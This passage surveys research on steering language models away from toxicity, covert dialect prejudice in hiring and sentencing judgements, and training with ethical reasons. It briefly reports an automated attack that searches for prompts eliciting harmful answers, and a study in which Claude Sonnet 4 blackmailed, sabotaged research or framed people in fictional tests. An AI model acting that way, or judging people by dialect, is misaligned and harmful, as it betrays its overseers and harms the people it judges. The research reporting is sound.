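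Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose when they made up more, though it stayed below the clean models' level. The experiment with repeating patterns doesn't predict this rise. One possible reason is that a model trained on more abuse has more toxicity to remove.

Strong steering also protected the 4chan model more than the clean model against an automated attack that searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers. It cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 38.5% in the 4chan model and from 80% to 46% in the clean model. Preference training also reduced toxicity more in models trained on some 4chan data.

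The choice of training texts affected how easily steering could remove toxicity, but it doesn't change what "Boche" means in English. So if steering fails to remove contempt cleanly from one model, that doesn't show that contempt is inseparable from the word's meaning. Filtering abuse out of the training data may also make it harder to steer the model away from abuse later.

It is unclear how far this applies to current models, which are much larger than Olmo-1B. 4chan also differs from C4 in slang, topics and format as well as toxicity. Training a model on polite posts from a similar forum would show which of these differences mattered.

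### Moral and other judgements

Toxicity scores are of little use for studying thick concepts, since a sentence that calls a guard cruel needn't be toxic. Liga and colleagues come closer to the subject by asking whether language models use the same internal components to evaluate a theft as they do to evaluate a rude remark or an ugly mural.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting a tent before a camping trip or forgetting it, and trimming the hedges of a historic mansion or hacking them. In another group, a thing or situation is better or worse, but nobody's conduct is in question. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept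 227: 80 moral pairs, 107 that involved another standard and 40 that were purely descriptive.

To measure a model's judgement, Liga and colleagues had it continue a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is". They added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". For each pair of phrases, they then reran the worse one with one attention head's output copied from the better one, and recorded how far the judgement moved. Repeating this for every head showed how much each one contributed to the judgement.

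In each of the 14 models, the researchers had used an earlier set of moral pairs to choose the ten heads that seemed most specialised for morality. If they were specialised, they should have accounted for a larger share of the total effect on the new moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in just "is". Disabling the ten heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, whether or not the standard was moral. It also removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in 400 scenarios by other researchers, while disabling random heads removed 1 to 3%.

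These heads also matter when something good or bad happens to a person and nobody does anything right or wrong. In prompts without "morally", they were just as important for pairs such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair".

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The features that had seemed moral responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to phrases about conduct. Changing the last word to "ethically" reduced the response to about four fifths of its strength, and changing it to "socially" reduced it to about half. A developer who steered with these features would mostly change how the model responds to a word. But the autoencoders captured little of the difference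 between paired phrases, so better ones might find features that depend on content.

The models represented which standard applied. Asked to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Topic alone doesn't explain this. The researchers also wrote "twins", pairs on the same topic such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs used the models' vectors to identify the moral member in 90% of the twins.

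But the information about the standard had little effect on the judgements. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better phrase by 2 to 11% in moral pairs, and by less or not at all in other pairs.

The experiment can't show whether a model could keep the description in "mocking" and lose the judgement. The models appear to have a shared mechanism for good and bad along with separate information about the standard, which fits the view of separabilists such as Elstein and Hurka. But the researchers read the judgements from thin words such as "good" and "wrong", and an inseparabilist would also expect a model to use a mechanism for thin verdicts when asked for one. Asking whether an act was cruel might use different components.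 The phrases in each pair also differ in both description and judgement, since mocking a child is a different act from comforting one.

The result is more useful as a warning about steering. Steering along one direction shifts every kind of judgement in these models, and the versions of it that the researchers computed from moral pairs and from non-moral pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. At 0.72, pushing a model's activations by 8 along one version also moves them by nearly 6 along the other. If contempt for Germans lies partly along this direction, steering away from that contempt could also make a model more reluctant to call a theft wrong or an argument bad. Liga and colleagues didn't study slurs, so this remains to be tested.

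### Removing a toxic subspace

A model may not represent toxicity along a single direction. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, studied feed-forward layers, which add a weighted sum of stored vectors, *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, to each token's vector. Some stored vectors make swear words more likely, but disabling the 500 most toxic ones in a small Qwen model lowered the toxicity score by only 0.04. One reason is that the weights can be negative. A vector that makes "heed" and "stable" more likely when its weight is positive makes swear words more likely when its weight is negative, so a search for toxic vectors would miss it.

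Duan and colleagues therefore remove a subspace, a set of several directions at right angles to each other. They call the method GLOSS, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and find the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs differ at each layer.
2. List the words that each direction makes most likely, and score the direction by how many of them appear on a list of bad words.
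3. Keep the directions with the highest scores from any layer, and combine them into a few perpendicular directions *v*₁, …, *vᵣ*.
4. Replace each feed-forward output matrix *W* with (*I* − *v*₁*v*₁ᵀ − … − *vᵣvᵣ*ᵀ)*W*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

The last step changes the model's weights, so it isn't strictly steering, but it has the same effect as projecting the directions out of every feed-forward output while the model runs.

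On RealToxicityPrompts, GLOSS reduced the average toxicity score of Qwen3-8B from 0.45 to 0.25, while perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. For Gemma2-9B, toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.23 and perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.4. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. This barely changed toxicity but raised perplexity more than GLOSS did in all four models compared, for example to 13.8 in Qwen3-8B. The toxic directions GLOSS removes apparently matter less for ordinary text than random ones do, which is good evidence that something the toxicity classifier detects can be removed without losing much else.

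GLOSS may mainly remove a vocabulary rather than contempt, because it selects directions by the swear words they make more likely. The top words for one toxic direction in the small Qwen model also include "kinda" and "gotta", which suggests that the direction represents informal speech as well as abuse. If so, the model could still express the same prejudices in formal language. Duan and colleagues note that a developer could replace the list of bad words with another signal, such as an indicator of implicit bias, which would better test whether the method can remove contempt.

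### A different direction for each prompt

GLOSS uses the same directions for every prompt. But a threat, a racist joke and a casual swear word have little in common, so a direction that averages over them may not suit any of them well. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing a new direction for each prompt. Their system finds the examples most similar to the prompt and averages the differences between their toxic and mild versions, giving the closest matches more weight. It then mixes the result with the overall average in a ratio of three to one.

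On statements based on ToxiGen, steering Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with one overall direction per attention head reduced toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183. Using separate directions for each prompt, based on 256 similar examples, reduced it to 0.173 but raised the perplexity of the outputs from 13.0 to 14.8. The overall directions left perplexity almost unchanged. With only 64 or 128 similar examples, the prompt-specific method did worse than the overall one on both measures. If each kind of toxicity needed its own direction, one might expect a smaller and more similar group of examples to work better. But averages over small groups are also noisier, so the experiment doesn't rule out that different kinds of toxicity need different directions.

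Wang and colleagues also found that steering too strongly makes the output much less fluent. When they steered 18 heads of a Mistral model and increased the strength from 2 to 5, toxicity fell from 0.29 to 0.05. But perplexity rose from 9.5 to 71.8, and a language model's rating of the output's fluency fell from 1.79 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of the drop in toxicity may reflect this loss of fluency, since text that barely makes sense is seldom toxic.

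Their study is also unusual because people judged the results. Two annotators rated 60 outputs from each version of LLaMA-3-8B as toxic (1) or not (0), without knowing which version had produced them. The average rating fell from 0.240 without steering to 0.184 with Wang and colleagues' overall directions. That is only about three fewer toxic outputs in 60, which is weak support for the automatic scores.

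*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method that lowers toxicity without using a toxicity direction. It makes small random changes to the vectors for the words in a prompt, measures how the toxicity score of the model's continuation changes, and moves the vectors in the direction that seems to lower the score. It repeats this a few times and stops once the score is below 0.5. The method can adapt to any prompt, but its success wouldn't show that the model represents toxicity separately from meaning, because it would work just as well if changing the subject were the easiest way to lower the score.

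### Steering only when necessary

Developers can reduce the side effects of steering by leaving harmless text alone. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) proposes DSAS, which trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate how toxic a token's vector looks, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is *g* and steering would turn the vector *h* into *h*′, the model uses (1 − *g*)*h* + *gh*′. A token with an estimate of 0.05 therefore gets only a twentieth of the full change.

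To show the difference without printing abuse, the researchers steered a model away from mentioning bananas. One prompt began a fairy tale about an old man in a forest and didn't mention bananas. Two ordinary steering methods made the model continue with remarks about computer code, and a third produced a passage about an ancient Chinese text. With DSAS, all three methods produced a plausible next sentence about the old man. So when steering damages unrelated text, the reason may simply be that the developer applied it to text that had nothing to remove.

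*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which numbers in each vector, called neurons, to change. It leaves a neuron unchanged if its values don't reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. It changes each of the others only if the current value is more typical of toxic text. Suppose a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. GAPS changes the neuron when its value is 1.6 but not when its value is 0.5, even if the rest of the vector looks toxic.

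The table gives each method's results before and after steering. Each study used its own prompts and classifier, so the toxicity figures are comparable only within a study. DSAS and GAPS report the percentage of toxic outputs, while the others report average scores. For DSAS and GAPS, perplexity measures how poorly the steered model predicts Wikipedia. A dash means the main results don't include MMLU.

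| Method and model | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues: toxic subspace removed, Qwen3-8B | 0.45 → 0.25 | 10.6 → 11.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues: overall directions, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 13.0 → 13.0 | – |
| The same study: directions for each prompt | 0.250 → 0.173 | 13.0 → 14.8 | – |
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues: difference of means, Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% → 14.2% | 10.7 → 11.1 | 74.2% → 73.1% |
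| The same study: difference of means with DSAS | 29.4% → 9.8% | 10.7 → 11.0 | 74.2% → 73.0% |
| Fereidouni and colleagues: DSAS alone, Gemma-3 4B | 6.52% → 3.52% | 16.1 → 15.8 | 0.586 → 0.573 |
| The same study: DSAS with GAPS | 6.52% → 0.48% | 16.1 → 16.5 | 0.586 → 0.569 |

The DSAS and GAPS studies both used, for each method, the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%, so their comparisons are fairly even. The MMLU figures for GAPS are the average probability the model gave to the right answer, not the share of questions it got right. The improvement was striking for Gemma-3 but smaller for Qwen-3 1.7B, where toxicity fell from 6.4% to 4.1% with DSAS and to 2.3% with GAPS added.

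These small losses don't show that contempt can be separated from the rest of a sentence's meaning. Wikipedia text and MMLU questions are rarely toxic, so DSAS and GAPS should do little when the model processes them. If a model is about to write "Lessing was Boche", DSAS will steer it strongly, which may also remove any meaning that overlaps with contempt. Perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't measure whether the model then writes "Lessing was German", "Lessing was Norwegian" or something unrelated.

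Camp's example of the burning building suggests a better test. Developers could steer a model away from toxicity while it summarises a bigot's warning that twenty-six people from a certain group are inside. If the summary still gave the number and the group, without the contempt, that would support two-layer theories much more directly than a good MMLU score does.

### Side effects

Developers can also just tell a model how to behave. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompts and retraining, on two of Google's Gemma models. They tried to make the models express each of 500 concepts and measured the effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and social bias, among other things. No steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. Stronger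 steering generally had larger side effects. Steering often still worked on prompts in other languages, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

These experiments added concepts to a model's output, so the results may not carry over to removing toxicity. But Duan and colleagues compared methods for reducing toxicity and found a similar pattern. Having Qwen3-8B examine its own output reduced its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.24, about the same as with GLOSS, and left its perplexity almost unchanged. Prompting depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, however. When Li and colleagues asked their clean version of Olmo-1B to be respectful, its toxicity on the same benchmark hardly changed.

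Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, that a steering direction's cosine similarity with the directions for other features is a poor predictor of side effects. They measured how steering three models towards one behaviour, such as thoroughness, affected each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a reliable side effect, and the typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

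The cosine between two steering directions can't always predict their side effects, partly because those effects can have opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. Of the pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this.

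The calculation with a cosine of 0.43 is therefore correct only for the change at the layer where the developer steers. Later layers can strengthen, weaken or reverse that change before the model outputs a word. Even if a developer corrects a contempt direction for its overlap with "German", steering with it could still make the model less accurate about who is German.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the effect of steering changes as it passes through the model's layers. They estimated this from the unsteered model's behaviour, and correctly predicted whether major side effects would increase or decrease a behaviour in 68 to 78% of cases. Their method needs only a steering direction for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so a developer could use it to estimate whether steering away from contempt would affect what a model says about nationality. Because roughly a quarter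 of the predictions were wrong, the developer would still have to steer the model and check its answers.

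## Prejudice that remains after training against offensive output

A person who stops saying "Boche" may still refuse to hire Germans. Similarly, a language model could lose its offensive vocabulary and go on judging people as before. To test this, researchers compare what a model says about a group named in the prompt with how it judges people when only a cue such as dialect suggests they belong to that group. Prejudice is overt in the first case and covert in the second. A model can be covertly prejudiced without writing anything even implicitly hateful, for example by recommending someone for a worse job.

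### Judging people by their dialect

In a matched-guise experiment, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to language models. It compares Standard American English with African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. For example, one text begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

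Hofmann and colleagues used two sets of texts. One contained 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. The other contained unrelated tweets, 2,000 in each dialect, which they included because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different subjects. The two sets gave similar results, so the researchers combined them, and the combined figures may therefore partly reflect subject matter.

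They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that people reported in any of four studies between 1933 and 2012. GPT-4's top five adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the prompt named African Americans, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

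The models also matched speakers to occupations. They associated African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of this association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

Language models judged defendants in two hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. In the first, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In the second, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English. These differences are hard to excuse because the text, such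 as a tweet about bad dreams, was irrelevant to the case.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models just respond badly to any dialect, or to any departure from standard grammar, and found that neither explanation was adequate.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what preference training contributes. Favourability is the average rating people gave the top adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

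| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives when the prompt names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives for African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved greatly, but the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. They suggest that data filters and human raters catch overt racism because people know to look for it, but that the usual process includes no check for covert racism.

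The comparison has only 18 data points, so it could have missed a modest improvement. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differ only in the training that followed the initial learning from text. When the model was asked whether "black" was related to words such as "revolver", the later training reduced agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it was asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

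Sun and colleagues found that the trained model tended to treat "black" in these pairings as a colour rather than a race. They think this is why it failed to apply the caution it had learned about race. When they altered a smaller Llama model's vectors so that "black" and "white" clearly meant races, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

They describe the rise to 91.4% as an increase in racial bias, but their own explanation makes this doubtful. If the model takes "black" to be a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may not be a judgement about people. Adding an explicit reference to colour left the figure almost unchanged, at 93.6%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", it fell to 38.5%, so the trained model leaned slightly the other way. The experiment shows that the effect of training depends on whether the model detects that race is involved, but it is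 weaker evidence that training made the model more prejudiced.

### Dialect and stated identity

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026) compares how models treat users who state their identity with how they treat users whose dialect suggests it. Haq and Saldías gave two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user wrote in standard English and said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

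Gemma failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and Qwen never refused. Most of the other failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. In those cases Gemma may just have misread an unfinished sentence.

Haq and Saldías tested Gemma on roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition. It evaded 630 when the user's biography said he was Black, 116 when he wrote in African American English, and 95 when he wrote in standard English without a biography. They conclude that using a dialect gets users past the model's safeguards, but their counts suggest that most of the reduction came from leaving out the biography. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than standard English without a biography.

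The two models also wrote slightly more negative sentences for dialect speakers. For Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, they mentioned vague "legal trouble" when the user claimed to be Black or Singaporean, but a corruption conviction when the user wrote in either dialect. Haq and Saldías treat such answers as less protective, but mentioning the conviction is also more informative. The negativity concerned the subject of the sentence, not the user, so the study doesn't show whether either model was prejudiced against dialect speakers.

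### Tests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, studied Hofmann's question in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts in both African American English and standard English and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the African American English versions professional 77 percentage points less often than the standard versions. They also called their authors hireable 31 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often. All 19 models showed the first two differences, and 16 showed the third.

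The largest difference, in judgements of how "professional" a text is, is also the easiest to defend. "Professional" is arguably a thick word, and judging a text unprofessional might mean only that it breaks the conventions of American offices, without endorsing those conventions. This defence doesn't work for the judgements about intelligence, because the two versions make the same statements.

Törnberg also gave the models short biographies that differed only in the person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average, whereas human employers have tended to favour white names. He suspects developers overcorrected a bias that is easy to check for. But 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average.

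In many real decisions, a model has to choose between people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate Hofmann's 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured the standard English version on nearly every trait, though most of the differences were small or moderate. When they rated both versions together, the differences generally grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger.

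When the models saw the tweets side by side, labeling each tweet's dialect tended to increase the differences further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann's finding that models respond more favorably when a prompt mentions race explicitly. But the two results are compatible, because Hofmann's explicit prompts named African Americans, while these prompts named a dialect and asked about the tweet. A model could have learned to praise a group of people and still disparage the way they write.

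Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They used African American English, Standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Negative adjectives were more probable after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than after Standard American English, but less probable after Nigerian Standard English. The models therefore can't have been responding only to signs that the speaker was Nigerian.

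These effects were small, only modestly larger than the changes from swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype. The largest increase for prospective neighbours was in "foreign". Abdullah and Orji call this xenophobic, but in an American neighbourhood "foreign" might also be a reasonable guess about where the speaker grew up.

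Together, the studies make it unlikely that ordinary preference training has removed dialect prejudice. Törnberg's study is the strongest evidence because it covers many models from different companies. Models released since these studies may do better.

### What changes inside the model

One common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers. Let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the probabilities that the original model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ the probabilities that the new model gives them. Training adjusts the new model's weights to reduce

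−ln σ(β[ln(*q*₊/*p*₊) − ln(*q*₋/*p*₋)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and β is a constant that affects how far the model drifts from the original. Suppose β is 1. Before training, the two models are identical and the formula gives 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the polite answer and halves that of the abusive one, it gives 0.22. As with a reward model, only the answers count, whatever associations lie behind them.

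In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of a small model, GPT-2 medium, before and after training against offensive output. The model's average toxicity score on prompts that tend to elicit abuse fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the stored vectors that make abusive words more likely hardly changed. The trained model activated these vectors less, and the researchers concluded that training had bypassed the capacity for toxic output without removing it.

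In a later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that the stored vectors were again almost the same after training, both in GPT-2 medium and in three larger models. But reduced activation of the most toxic vectors explained only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in activation across the feed-forward layers, and some of these shifts promoted the opposite of toxic language.

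A model needs to represent abusive words to recognise them, explain them or translate a novel that contains them, so the surviving vectors need not be hidden prejudice. Williamson's historian knows what "Boche" means and has no contempt for Germans. The vectors that Lee and colleagues found mostly promote swear words and insults, so their survival doesn't show how the model would judge a job applicant. The dialect experiments are better evidence of how a model judges people.

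### Why suppression may still be worthwhile

Stopping a chatbot's abusive output is worthwhile even if its judgements stay as prejudiced as before, because what it writes can do harm whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions. A teenager who asks for help with homework and gets a racial slur is worse off than one who gets a polite answer from an equally prejudiced model. Abusive output can also spread contempt to readers who did not feel it before, and end up in the training data of later models.

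Hofmann and colleagues worry that developers will see overt prejudice fall and assume they have solved the problem. The risk is real because a company that tested its model only with names might conclude from results like Törnberg's that the model was fair to Black applicants. But the remedy is to test for covert prejudice as well, since leaving the slurs in would not help dialect speakers get jobs.

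There is also some evidence that training can change models' judgements. Models now favour minority names when deciding whom to hire, and if Törnberg is right that training caused this, it changed more than their vocabulary. He didn't compare the models before and after training, however, so his explanation remains a guess.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to change judgements directly. They trained a Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the same scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the difference between dialects for about half the traits. When the model rated tweets side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Training on one kind of judgement evidently doesn't guarantee improvement on another, even when the tweets and traits are of the same kind.

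### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Developers can't train a model on every judgement it might make, so they need training that carries over to new cases. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, which it uses to train them. Earlier versions mainly listed principles, while this one explains the reasons for them.

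Someone who thinks description and evaluation can't be separated in thick concepts has reason to favour this approach. If no neutral description covers all cruel acts, no list of forbidden acts will cover them either, and a model has to learn what is bad about cruelty to recognise a new case. A model with dialect prejudice, for example, could obey a rule against insulting African Americans and still recommend them for worse jobs. If it had learned that people deserve equal consideration, and why, it might treat both the insult and the recommendation as wrong.

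Many separabilists would also approve of teaching reasons. Elstein and Hurka, for example, agree that evaluation helps determine which acts are cruel. So if teaching reasons works better than teaching rules, that won't settle the dispute between separabilists and their opponents.

The best evidence that training works better when the examples include ethical reasoning comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations with an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on examples in which an AI system did not act on similar incentives reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also contained ethical reasoning about the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

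A smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well even though it looked much less like the test. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to behave in one kind of story. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways, so we can't credit the benefit to the reasons alone.

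In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared models trained on constitutions that gave the same rules but different reasons, or no reasons, and found little difference in how the models behaved. But the only substantive reasons they tried appealed to American interests. The result is therefore only weak evidence against teaching moral reasons, because a model that avoids harming people to protect trust in American technology hasn't learned why harming them is wrong.

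Neither study was designed to measure prejudice. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same rules about treating people fairly, give only one copy the reasons for the rules, and leave dialect out of both sets of training data. Researchers could then repeat the matched-guise experiments on jobs and criminal verdicts. If the copy given the reasons treated the two dialects more equally than the other copy did, learning the reasons would have changed a judgement that the rules didn't cover.
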